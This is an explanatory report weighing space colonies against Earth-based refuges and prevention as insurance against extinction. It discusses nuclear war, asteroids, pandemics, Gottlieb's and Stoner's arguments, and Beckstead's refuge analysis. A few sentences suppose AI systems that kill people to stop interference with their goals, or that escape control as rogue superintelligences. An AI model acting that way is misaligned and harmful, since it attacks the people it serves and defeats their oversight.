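# Which Extinction Risks Would a Self-Sustaining Population Beyond Earth Survive? Nuclear War, Antimatter Weapons and Gamma-Ray Bursts

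## What it means for humanity to survive a catastrophe beyond Earth

Advocates of space settlement argue that people living permanently on the Moon, on Mars or in free space could carry on the species if a disaster killed everyone on Earth. Today such a disaster would end humanity, because the few people in orbit depend on the ground for food, spare parts and a way home. A population that did not depend on Earth would prevent extinction in some disasters. In others it would make no difference, either because people on Earth would survive anyway or because the settlers would die too. Advocates and critics have debated the idea since the Cold War, and they often confuse ideas that need separate names.

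### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being, wherever they live. It is much harder to cause than a very large number of deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and that the diseases European colonists carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous people there. Even in the Americas, the survivors had descendants. A disaster that killed 99% of people now alive would leave more than 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. Researchers call events of this kind global catastrophes but don't agree on a threshold. One proposal sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, another at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

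A catastrophe can go on to end the species in two ways, as Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg explain in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). It can kill everyone outright, or it can leave some people alive and take away their means of lasting. Dust from an asteroid impact might stop crops from growing for so many years that the survivors starve. A war might wreck civilisation so badly that nobody rebuilds it, and some later danger, one that a technological society could easily have avoided, then kills the people who remain. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write the probability that a given danger causes extinction as a product:

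p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends the species. Arms control and asteroid searches lower c, and early detection of an epidemic lowers g. A colony lowers e, but it does nothing for the billions of people who may die in the global catastrophe itself. Since halving any one of the factors halves p, much of the disagreement between advocates of settlement and their critics is about which factor is cheapest to halve.

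Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples that leave people alive: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never recover advanced technology, a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world, or a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. If Earth became uninhabitable while people lived comparably good lives in settlements elsewhere, Greaves would not count the loss of Earth as an existential catastrophe, because physical location has no moral importance in itself.

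If a few thousand people survived under a Martian hillside, and their descendants never did more than survive, the colony would have prevented extinction but probably not an existential catastrophe.

### Colonies, outposts and refuges

A self-sustaining colony is a settlement beyond Earth that can feed itself, raise new generations and replace its own equipment with no deliveries from Earth. No such settlement exists. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, similarly defines a colony as a self-sustaining, Earth-independent and preferably permanent home for human life in space.

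So far, people have lived beyond Earth only in outposts supplied from it. By November 2025, successive crews had lived aboard the International Space Station for 25 years without a break, but we can learn little from this about survival without Earth, because the crews are adults on temporary postings who depend on cargo from Earth and advice from engineers on the ground. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) estimates how long each essential item would last by dividing its usable stock by the rate at which that stock shrinks once deliveries stop. The settlement lasts only as long as the item that runs out first. An outpost with ten years of food but one year of some indispensable medicine or machine part would therefore last about one year. In a self-sustaining colony, no essential stock shrinks in this way, and people have healthy children who grow up to replace them.

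By this standard, a city on Mars that had to import its electronics would still be an outpost, however large, prosperous or permanent it was. Turyshev thinks settlements supplied from Earth are a credible goal, but that nobody can yet say when one could become independent, because of problems with health, industry and repair.

A refuge is a place, on Earth or off it, meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, adds that it should help people rebuild afterwards. The most demanding type is the surface-independent refuge, which needs no sunlight, outside air, harvests or anything else from the Earth's surface. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, who introduced the term in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), note that it could be underground, under water or in space.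 A self-sustaining colony would be a refuge of this type, but a refuge need not be a colony, since a bunker with five years of food is enough if the surface becomes livable again in four.

### Three questions to put to any danger

Whether a colony would save the species from a particular danger depends on three questions:

1. Would the event kill everyone on Earth, including people in shelters and remote places?
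2. Would it reach the colony?
3. Could the colony then live on without Earth?

A colony prevents extinction only if the answers are yes, no and yes.

The asteroid that made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across, and its impact is the leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. If an asteroid that size struck Earth, Mars would be unharmed. Even Ian Stoner, the philosopher whose case against settling Mars Gottlieb sets out to answer, accepts this. If the impact and the dark, cold years after it killed everyone on Earth, a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the only reason humanity continued.

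A settlement on Mars would make no difference to humanity's long-term survival in at least three cases. If a few thousand people in bunkers live through the dark years after an asteroid impact, the species survives with or without Mars. If the settlement is an outpost with two years of spare parts, its people outlive everyone else by about two years. If the catastrophe is a slow-acting disease that someone carried to Mars on the last ship, the colonists die of it too.

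In the asteroid case, the doubt is about whether everyone on Earth would die. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord considers the risk of extinction from a ten-kilometre impact high but survival possible, while other scholars expect some populations to survive. Stoner finds a species-ending impact "genuinely difficult to imagine". A ten-kilometre impact is also very unlikely. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that any asteroid of that size will hit Earth in the coming century.

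A disaster could destroy civilisation without killing everyone on Earth, a possibility people tend to overlook. Beckstead's inventory of existing refuges includes American nuclear submarines, which typically carry crews of more than 100 and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. It also includes more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who live without modern technology and meet few outsiders who might infect them. Beckstead judges that it would be very hard for any catastrophe a refuge could help with to kill all of these groups at once. He describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will be able to bring about a recovery that people outside could not manage alone. A colony is the same bet, but it would cost much more.

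Turyshev shows that, for a colony that is already running, the reduction in the probability of extinction equals the probability that everyone on Earth dies multiplied by the conditional survival probability, which is the chance that the colony survives given that everyone on Earth has died. If, for illustration, the first number is 1% over a century and the second is 0.9, the colony lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points. The condition matters because whatever kills everyone on Earth may also threaten the colony, so a colony that is very likely to survive an ordinary century might be much less likely to survive a century in which that happens.

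A common-cause risk is a danger that can destroy several populations through the same event or mechanism. Turyshev's examples are shared pathogens, software, command systems, conflict and astronomical events. A flash of radiation could hit two planets in one event, or a fault in control software that both planets run could cause failures years apart. Distance protects against some of these dangers but not others, so it makes little sense to call a colony "safe" without naming the danger.

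Whether a Mars colony would protect humanity from war is disputed. Stoner holds that it would not, because "we carry these threats to ourselves everywhere we go". Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war could happen on Mars, but that a war on Earth need not break out there too. Stoner may well be right that colonists would be no more peaceful than anyone else, but extinction requires both populations to die before either can resettle the other's territory, and Gottlieb's point is that one war on Earth does not cause this.

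### Why it matters whether somebody is aiming

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also sort dangers by how they start. A natural risk, such as an asteroid, has no human cause. An accident risk is a known possibility that a few people set off unintentionally, as when a faulty warning system leads a government to launch its missiles. A malicious risk comes from a small group that wants to do enormous damage. In a conflict risk, large numbers of people harm each other on purpose, usually to achieve something else.

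Distance protects a colony better from dangers that nobody aims, such as asteroids and mistaken launches, than from deliberate attack. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it would take extraordinary bad luck for an unaimed danger to reach everyone, unless it is present everywhere or people carry it with them. They call the deliberate case agency risk, and observe that someone trying to leave no survivors can anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them. A colony on Mars would be safe from an asteroid on course for Earth, but an attacker with rockets could predict the planet's position and reach it within months.

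Much then depends on what the attacker wants. In *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, Nick D and Rob S (2019) expect colonies to be out of range of existing nuclear weapons and probably low on the list of targets in a nuclear war. That is reasonable if the war is between governments that want to win and the colony belongs to none of them. But a group that wants everybody dead would have reason to attack the colony too. Such groups are rare, but ÓhÉigeartaigh points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and hoped to wipe out all of humanity except several thousand of its own members. The attacker could also be an AI system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include among their cases of agency risk an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

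### Three dangers and three positions

Nuclear war, antimatter weapons and gamma-ray bursts leave different parts of the test uncertain. Nuclear war is an Earth-bound disaster. Its widest effect would be nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that follow when burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, and none of that soot would reach another world. But nuclear war might not kill everyone on Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

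Antimatter is made of antiparticles and turns wholly into energy when it meets ordinary matter. Nobody has built an antimatter weapon, but in principle a small amount would do great damage. In this report, antimatter weapons represent deliberate attacks, in which someone may also send a warhead to the colony.

A gamma-ray burst is a short, narrowly beamed flash of high-energy radiation from a collapsing star or from merging neutron stars. A beam from another star system would be far wider than the solar system by the time it arrived, so Earth, the Moon and Mars would all lie inside it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat a burst that strikes the whole planet as a ubiquity risk, meaning one that is present everywhere people are or could plausibly be, and they suggest settlements on other planets as a future guard against such risks. Those settlements would protect people well against a poison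 in Earth's air. A settlement on a neighbouring planet would still be inside a burst's beam, although the exposure would not necessarily kill the people there.

People who accept all these distinctions still take three broad positions on what to do. Supporters of settlement see a second population as insurance. The forum essay *Space settlement and the time of perils* states the basic idea, that humans, like other species, seem more likely to survive if they are spread widely. It replies to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that settling space would make the risk of extinction very low.

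Others would protect people on Earth first, by preventing disasters and building shelters. Nick D and Rob S ended up close to this view, agreeing that shelters on Earth give similar protection at a much lower price. *Space Sustainability* (2026) accepts asteroid deflection as a legitimate goal but calls the idea of a "Planet B" an illusion that encourages complacency about ecological problems on Earth.

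The remaining position is that settlement adds dangers of its own. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) accepts that spreading across many star systems hedges against any single astronomical event. It also raises the possibility that settlers who have lost contact with Earth return after a few million years, better armed, and want it for themselves. That danger is remote, but the same reasoning applies to any colony that becomes able to attack Earth, and a colony on Mars could gain that ability far sooner.

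## The case for a second population as insurance

People have argued for a second population for more than forty years, but the disaster they feared has changed. In the 1970s it was usually nuclear war or running out of raw materials. Both fears encouraged Americans to imagine colonies in space, according to The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, which discusses an essay by the historian Peter Westwick.

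Louis Halle, a scholar of international relations who had worked at the US State Department, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1980 that once people lived permanently in space, a nuclear war on Earth could no longer end humanity. A colony would provide this protection even if every arms control treaty failed. Such treaties work only if rival governments agree, and that January President Carter had asked the Senate to delay ratifying SALT II, which limited American and Soviet missiles.

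The physicist Stephen Hawking took the argument to a much larger audience. He told the *Daily Telegraph* in 2001 that he did not expect humanity to last another thousand years unless it spread into space, because too many accidents can happen to life on one planet. In 2006 he gave sudden global warming, nuclear war and a genetically engineered virus as examples. Small risks add up over a thousand years. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the species each year has about a 63% chance of doing so in that time.

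Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, looked much further ahead. "In the long run a single-planet species will not survive," he said in the Washington Post's *NASA's Griffin* (2005), citing the mass extinctions that have wiped out species every 30 million years on average. In AFP's *Space key to mankind's survival* (2008), he said he thought human survival depended on exploring space. But at the rate he cited, the chance of a mass extinction in any one century is about 1 in 300,000, and many species survive mass extinctions, so his evidence is a reason to leave Earth eventually but hardly any reason to hurry.

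### Musk's version

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, is now the best-known advocate. At a festival in Texas in March 2018 he said that a self-sustaining base on Mars would be more likely than a Moon base to survive a world war, because it is farther away. A missile could reach the Moon in days but would take months to reach Mars, and the launch windows that need the least fuel come only about every two years, so colonists would at least have warning.

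Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, prefers Mars to the Moon for practical reasons unrelated to war. A Martian day is just over 24 hours long, whereas a lunar day lasts about 28 Earth days, and the Moon's temperature swings by more than 300 °C between day and night. Mars also has plenty of water ice and a thin atmosphere, which blocks some radiation and which settlers could compress to pressurise their buildings.

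In July 2026 Musk claimed that Mars would also shield humanity from pandemics and rogue AI. The claim is plausible for a fast-moving disease, because the voyage takes several months and would act as a quarantine. Distance protects much less against rogue AI, because software can be sent to Mars by radio in minutes.

That December, Musk made a different proposal in the first episode of *God Coded*, a programme by the American magazine *Tablet*. He suggested storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026). He feared a new dark age in which people forget how to build and maintain modern technology, as Western Europeans lost some Roman engineering skills after the empire fell. Amoussou (2026), in *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de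 l’humanité*, lists the dangers behind the proposal as world war, another major catastrophe and an AI that nobody can control. Reports disagree about how the store would work. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes archives etched in stone or something similar, while InternetUA reports that Musk did not explain the storage medium or how later generations would access the contents.

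The main difficulty with an archive on the Moon is getting access to its contents. A library cannot prevent extinction, because it needs living readers, but it could prevent an existential catastrophe by helping survivors who would otherwise never rebuild. Survivors who have forgotten how to maintain modern technology have no rockets, however, so they could use the archive only if they still had radios and somebody, or some very durable transmitter, broadcast it to them. Access also mattered in Musk's Roman example, where the help came from a second population within travelling distance. Much of the ancient learning that Western Europeans later recovered came from Constantinople and the Arabic-speaking world, where people had gone on copying and using it.

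### The argument step by step

Musk has compared settling Mars to backing up a hard drive. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, turns this idea into an argument about "pockets" of humanity, meaning separate groups of people:

1. A catastrophe can cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation only if it affects every pocket.
2. Making the pockets catastrophe-independent vastly lowers the chance that one event affects them all.
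3. Settling space would make the pockets catastrophe-independent.

It follows that settling space would vastly lower the chance of a catastrophe that affects everyone.

The argument's weak point is its definition of independence. Gottlieb calls two pockets catastrophe-independent if a catastrophe in one does not *necessarily* cause a catastrophe in the other. By that standard, Earth and Mars would count as independent even if 99 of every 100 disasters spread from one to the other, and the second premise would then be false. For the argument to work, most serious dangers would usually have to stay on one planet. Gottlieb partly concedes this. He accepts that some dangers, perhaps including a misaligned artificial superintelligence, may be common-cause risks, but replies that a colony would still remove the rest. That reply is sound, but the colony's value then depends on how large the remaining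 risks are.

He does not consider the case conclusive and accepts that other projects might reduce the risk more for the same money. He also points to the falling cost of rockets. By 2018 SpaceX's Falcon 9 had cut the price of reaching low Earth orbit about twentyfold, to $2,720 per kilogram, though reaching orbit would be only a small part of a colony's cost.

### Stoner's objection and Gottlieb's answer

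Ian Stoner's case against settling Mars, published in 2017, is mainly moral. It rests on what he calls the principle of scientific conservation. People may investigate an object of scientific interest destructively only if doing so does not threaten what makes the object valuable and no adequate alternative exists. Gottlieb's 2019 reply restates the objection in four steps:

1. People have an obligation not to violate the principle, although weightier reasons could override it.
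2. Colonising Mars would violate the principle.
3. No weightier moral reason overrides the obligation in the case of Mars.
4. If no weightier reason overrides it, people ought not to colonise Mars.

Gottlieb grants everything except step 3. The weightier reason, he thinks, is that a colony would improve humanity's chance of surviving.

To support this, he imagines that archaeologists find a new pyramid at Giza containing a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer. Nobody can remove the vial without destroying the pyramid, and Gottlieb takes it as obvious that doing so would be permissible. Extinction would be worse than cancer, so he reasons that if a cure justifies the loss of a pyramid, protecting the species justifies damage to Mars. He then changes the story to meet objections. In one version, the vial has only a 30% chance of working, which he offers as a conservative estimate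 of a Mars colony's chance of success. In another, it holds one essential ingredient of a cure, as Mars might be a stepping stone to a better home. In a third, getting the vial means destroying a box that is the only other evidence of an alien civilisation. He expects most people to take the vial in the first two cases, and thinks taking it is at least arguable in the third.

The comparison makes the colony look like a better bet than it is. Cancer is killing people now, so a vial that works is certain to save lives, whereas a colony that works matters only if everyone on Earth dies. If the colony has a 30% chance of success and, for illustration, such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the century after its founding, the chance that the colony saves humanity from extinction in that century is at most 0.3%. A closer parallel would be destroying the pyramid for a vaccine against a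 disease that will probably never appear, but would kill everybody if it did. Many people might still make that trade, but the choice is no longer obvious. Gottlieb himself notes that cancer is a present threat in a way that an asteroid strike or a global nuclear war is not.

Stoner also argues that Mars looks like the best protection only when people leave out the alternatives, such as asteroid detection and deflection, seed banks, and better stores of knowledge on Earth. Gottlieb answers that asteroid defence deals only with asteroids, while a colony's distance could also protect it from other dangers, including pandemics. This is a good reason to think a colony would add some protection, but a weaker reason to think it would add more than any other project, because several narrow measures might together cover more risk than a colony would.

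The second question becomes unavoidable when Gottlieb sketches an argument that people are actually obliged to settle Mars:

1. People have an obligation to ensure the long-term survival of humanity.
2. If so, they have an obligation to carry out those feasible projects that make long-term survival most likely.
3. Colonising Mars is one of those projects.

He assumes an obligation to ensure humanity's survival, and admits that defending it would take work. One difficulty comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which concerns choices that determine who will exist. If humanity dies out, the later generations who would have been wronged never exist, so it is hard to say who was owed the obligation.

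Gottlieb treats it as innocuous to move from an obligation to ensure human survival to an obligation to pursue the projects that do so most effectively. Read literally, though, the second obligation would require people to spend almost any sum for a tiny gain in safety. He weakens it by allowing moral and practical limits on what counts as feasible, and by noting that other obligations may outweigh it.

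The argument depends most on the claim about Mars itself. He says this claim needs a more detailed defence, ideally a full comparison with measures such as cutting nuclear stockpiles and limiting climate change, but he does not attempt that comparison. He is firmer about timing, arguing that people don't wait until they are dying to buy health insurance, and that a government that began a colony only after spotting an asteroid on course for Earth might not finish in time.

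### Why governments would undervalue it

If a colony were worth building, would governments build it? Gottlieb doubts it, for two reasons.

Most people care less about benefits that arrive later and go to strangers. Economists express this as a discount rate. At 5% a year, a benefit F that arrives in t years is worth F / 1.05^t today, so a person's well-being a century from now counts for 0.76% of the same well-being now. Gottlieb thinks it almost certainly indefensible to discount people's lives merely because they come later, but his argument rests on the fact that people do it. He cites a telephone survey in which respondents would give up 45 lives in a hundred years to save one today, and another study that found a ratio as high as 243 to 1. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Shane Frederick let people fill in the number themselves, the median answer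 implied a ratio of only 3.2 to 1, which would be a far smaller obstacle.

The other reason is that everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, whoever pays for it. The United States has about 4.5% of the world's people, so if it paid for a colony alone, it would receive only a small share of the benefit, even counting only people now alive. Most of the benefit would go to later generations, who cannot vote or pay. Each generation therefore has an incentive to leave the job to the next, and politicians who face frequent elections have little reason to act sooner.

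Gottlieb recognises that asteroid defence and shelters suffer from the same neglect, but he thinks the problem is worse for colonies because they take longer and bring fewer benefits along the way. Companies might mine helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, on the Moon, but they would need only a small outpost. Public enthusiasm for space also fades. NASA's share of US federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 0.5% in 2018, and in a 1972 survey, the year of the last Moon landing, more than 60% of respondents thought the country was spending too much on space exploration.

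This is a reason to expect too little spending on a colony if a colony is worth having, but it doesn't show that one is. An outside observer could not tell whether a government declined to fund a colony because the colony was a bad idea or because the government was short-sighted.

### A century or a billion years

Advocates often conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that a colony would insure humanity against disasters in the next century or so. The other is that humanity cannot survive for a billion years if it stays on Earth.

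In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) answers a critic who expects settlement to lead to war. Long-term arguments for settlement usually cite the slowly brightening Sun, which will make Earth too hot for people in roughly a billion years. Ćirković argues that natural disasters would end humanity long before then. He takes the traditional estimate that an asteroid impact has about a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction in any given year, and adds that the largest volcanic eruptions are about twice as likely.

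If h is the yearly chance of extinction and it stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is

S = e^(−h × t)

The asteroid figure alone gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per century. At that rate, the chance of lasting a billion years is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

The figure is shaky. Ćirković cites an objection from Seth Baum, a co-author of the work on refuges, that nobody has studied the effects of a large impact on people well enough to give a probability of extinction. A more serious problem is that the argument does not fully support the paper's title. Ćirković concludes that people can survive on Earth for only a tiny part of its habitable future unless they develop "massive and extensive space technology", but that technology could include spacecraft that deflect asteroids, which need no settlers. He also accepts that refuges, food stocks and banks of data and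 DNA could prolong humanity's time on Earth, although he thinks many such measures would work more efficiently in space. His broader reason for settlement is that Earth's biosphere is a single system, which is always more fragile than several. That is persuasive over a billion years, because something unforeseen is very likely to happen in that time.

Musk has himself weakened the argument that people will have to leave Earth as the Sun brightens. Alexandrova (2026) reports in *Musk Has Figured Out How to Save the Earth* that he proposed launching satellites from the Moon to regulate the sunlight reaching Earth for a billion years. If that worked, the brightening would not force anyone to leave.

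The billion-year claim requires that people survive the nearer dangers, that nothing they do from Earth can hold off the distant ones for good, and that at least some settlements escape whatever ends life here. In the very long run, that means settling other star systems, with the solar system as a first step. The claim does not require haste, since by the asteroid estimate, waiting a thousand years adds a risk of about 1 in 100,000. Gottlieb mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's separate argument for hurrying, that with every delay, people who could have lived in space never will. But that argument is about how many people will live, and it would apply even if extinction were impossible. A critic of SpaceX interviewed in Nautilus' *The Race to Colonize Mars Perpetuates a Dangerous Religion* remarks that many people have more pressing concerns than the expanding Sun. This is a correct objection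 to settling Mars soon because of the Sun.

The insurance argument requires a real chance that everyone on Earth will die fairly soon. Past mass extinctions and the future of the Sun don't establish such a chance, because natural disasters of that size are so rare. The case has to rest on dangers that people create. The colony must also be out of reach of those dangers, give more protection than the same money would buy on Earth, and be able to survive without Earth before the disaster comes. Gottlieb, who wants a colony of a million people so that it could absorb serious losses, cites an estimate that it would need at least a hundred years to become able to grow its own food. Unless automation greatly shortens that time, a colony begun today would give no protection this century against war, pandemics or rogue AI, which are the dangers Musk gives as reasons to build one.

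## The case for prevention and refuges on Earth instead

Most critics of the insurance argument accept that a second population would make humanity safer, but they object to putting it on Mars because a sealed shelter on Earth could protect people sooner and for far less money. Some would rather spend the money on preventing disasters, which would also save the billions of people who would not fit in any shelter.

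### A ruined Earth and an undamaged Mars

Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity and less than 1% of its air pressure, and almost all its accessible water is ice. Very few disasters would leave Earth in that state. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, survivors might have a dark sky and no harvests, but they could still go outside without a pressure suit, melt snow to drink and raise children in normal gravity. *The Folly of the Martian Back-Up Plan* (2018), an article in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, concludes, "Even Earth after total nuclear war would be easier to live on."

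A Mars colony and a long-lasting shelter on Earth need much of the same equipment: sealed greenhouses, machines that clean the air, a power supply and workshops that can make spare parts. If a thousand people could run a small economy with this equipment, without help from a living planet, most disasters that kill by ruining harvests could no longer end the species, wherever those people lived. The hard part is inventing that economy, and sending it to Mars adds the cost of transport. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* similarly argues that people able to make another planet habitable could more easily use the same skills to restore a damaged Earth.

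Mars might be the better refuge in some cases. A large enough asteroid could heat Earth's air by hundreds of degrees, and extreme heat is harder to live with than extreme cold. A reactor can warm a habitat in the cold, but a habitat in very hot surroundings must constantly pump out its own heat. Mars might also be better if the danger on Earth were alive or hostile, such as a lethal organism in the soil or an army hunting for survivors.

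The argument also leaves a practical gap, because the equipment has to be on Earth, with people inside it, before the disaster. A thriving colony on Mars would prove that such shelters were possible, but people would still have to build and occupy them. In an exchange quoted in Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony*, the podcast host Robert Wiblin accepts that a colony could help, but thinks that comparable protection is available on Earth far more cheaply and easily. Paul Crowley asks instead whether a colony would protect humanity much better than an equally well-funded system of shelters. This is a fairer test, since the budget for one colony would pay for many shelters. Turyshev similarly asks advocates of a refuge beyond Earth to show that it has a benefit against a specific threat after accounting for the alternatives.

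### What it takes to seal people in

Nick D and Rob S wrote their essay for a contest on the blog Slate Star Codex that paired people who disagreed. One initially favoured colonies and the other closed shelters on Earth. Their main evidence about sealed living came from Biosphere 2, a three-acre greenhouse complex in Arizona where eight people spent two years from September 1991. Over 16 months, bacteria in the rich soil used up so much oxygen that its level in the air fell from 20.9% to 14.5%. The residents struggled to climb stairs and do basic arithmetic until staff brought in liquid oxygen. Nobody had foreseen this, or that trees grown without wind would be too weak to hold themselves up.

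On Mars, the same fault could have killed the crew. That is a strong reason to develop closed habitats on Earth first, where people can leave if a test fails. It doesn't mean a shelter on Earth would be easy to run after a catastrophe, when no truck would bring oxygen. William Dempster, Biosphere 2's chief engineer, said that supplying energy and all the other outside conditions independently would make the problem orders of magnitude harder.

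Their cost comparison is less convincing. For Mars, they take Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million and scale it down to 16,000 people, to get $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. But a settlement of 16,000 would still need most of the industries of a large city, so its cost would probably not shrink in proportion. For Earth, they start from the price of the world's largest office building, about $1 billion, and arrive at $250,000 for each of 4,000 families. That also totals $1 billion, so the estimate includes nothing for the food and energy systems they say the shelter would need. A shelter would almost certainly be cheaper, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

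They also accept that after an asteroid strike or an all-out nuclear war, a shelter would have to withstand much the same conditions as a colony. The difference in cost between a shelter and a colony would therefore be smallest for shelters built to survive the worst disasters.

### How often a refuge would matter

Suppose a refuge worked as planned. Beckstead examined when it would decide whether humanity recovered, and found few cases. He collected the dangers that earlier writers had proposed and sorted them by whether the bet on a refuge would pay off:

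1. Some would destroy the refuge too. He calls these "overkill" and includes runaway AI, alien invasion and self-copying nanomachines that consume all living things.
2. Some are "underkill", meaning that they would leave plenty of people and resources outside. Earthquakes and hurricanes belong here, because physical limits stop them from becoming global disasters.
3. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could damage the environment for so long that waiting in a refuge would not help.
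4. An engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb might conceivably kill everyone outside.
5. Asteroids, the largest volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could cause worldwide famine or the collapse of society.

For a refuge to hold the only survivors of a pandemic, the disease would have to reach even largely uncontacted peoples, which Beckstead thinks would take a special effort, such as spraying them from aircraft. A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing that the explosion turns into radioactive cobalt, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years. About a thousandth would remain after 53 years, but existing shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food. Beckstead found no public record of anyone building such a bomb, and cites doubts from a 1950 analysis that its fallout could spread evenly enough to kill everybody.

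In a famine, a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the world's grain, livestock and fish. They would save the species only if everyone outside shared or fought over the remaining food until nobody had enough, and an armed group that seized a grain silo could survive as well as the people in the refuge. Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a collapse, which today would mean over 800,000 people, many of them farmers and hunters. A refuge could still help by keeping tools, food and skilled people together while other survivors were scattered.

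Existing shelters already partly serve as refuges. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and food for four and a half months. American bunkers for government officials are less promising, because officials might not reach them before missiles arrive, and one of the main sites was originally for men only.

Beckstead's point about underkill applies equally to a colony, since survivors elsewhere on Earth would make both a refuge and a colony unnecessary. His point about lasting environmental damage does not apply to a colony, because colonists would never have to return to Earth. A shelter that could support its people for generations would share this advantage, but one stocked for a few years would not.

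Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, think Beckstead is too pessimistic. They note that ten-kilometre asteroids are about 30 times rarer than one-kilometre ones, and that 100-kilometre bodies are 30 times rarer again. If a refuge helps only at around ten kilometres, then 97% of impacts are too small for it to matter, 3% are the right size and 0.1% kill its occupants too. The small impacts do not threaten extinction, so the refuge would succeed in about 30 of every 31 impacts that do. This argument works well for asteroids, but not for dangers that people design. Turchin and Green treat a malicious superintelligence as certain to kill people in refuges too, and nobody knows how the severity of engineered diseases would be distributed.

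### Prevention and the backup plan

Beckstead conjectures that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or on producing food in a crisis, would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Turyshev cites a successful test of asteroid deflection, in which NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid in 2022 and changed the time it takes to circle its larger companion by 33 minutes. Deflecting a dangerous asteroid would still depend on early warning and on what the asteroid was made of.

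Defence against disease is less proven. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was running biosecurity funding at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a plan his team thinks could at least halve the risk of extinction from biological catastrophe. It includes stockpiling reusable respirators and making buildings safe to breathe in while scientists develop treatments. In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie presents this as a backup in case prevention fails. The estimate comes from the plan's own designers, but even a smaller reduction would be valuable. Halving the risk would do as much to prevent extinction from disease as a colony with a 50% chance of surviving if everyone on Earth died, and it would also save people on Earth.

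Food research could help in several kinds of disaster. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade* (2024) studies foods including sugar made from wood and protein grown from methane, neither of which depends much on the present climate. This research is at an early stage. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first growth-chamber test of staple crops in such conditions.

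Gottlieb's objection to asteroid defence also applies to other preventive measures, since each deals with only some dangers and nobody can prevent a disaster they have not thought of. Beckstead replies that unforeseen disasters would probably resemble the known ones, in which refuges rarely matter. That guess is reasonable but hard to test, and it still leaves some value in a refuge that is not designed for any particular danger.

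### Designing a refuge cut off from the surface

Baum and colleagues consider independence from the surface the best standard for a refuge on Earth, because it protects people from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors. But it also makes food and heat difficult to manage.

Stored food takes up space. Crops freshen the air, but growing them under lamps takes a great deal of power, and growing them in natural sunlight requires access to the surface. Making food chemically uses energy more efficiently, but people may not enjoy eating it. Almost all the energy that people, lamps and machines use ends up as heat, and rock carries heat away slowly, so an underground refuge with no other way to shed it would grow steadily hotter. To remove the heat, Baum and colleagues suggest laying networks of pipes, or building beside running groundwater or inside ice.

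They also want the refuge to always house enough people to repopulate the world, since nobody can predict when a catastrophe will come. But a secret, sealed refuge is hard to reach and unpleasant to live in, which makes it difficult to attract enough residents to keep it full.

One proposal for reducing the cost of refuges beyond Earth is to attach them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or profit. This would save money on rockets and landing sites, but less on the refuge itself, because a scientific base needs only a few adults on temporary postings, while a refuge needs families, years of reserves and its own industry.

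The cheapest recent shelter design depends on the surface. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* describes a plastic tent set up inside a larger building, such as a garage or warehouse. It is meant for an accident with mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to fight them. Fans push air into the tent through a series of filters, and the higher pressure inside keeps unfiltered air from leaking in.

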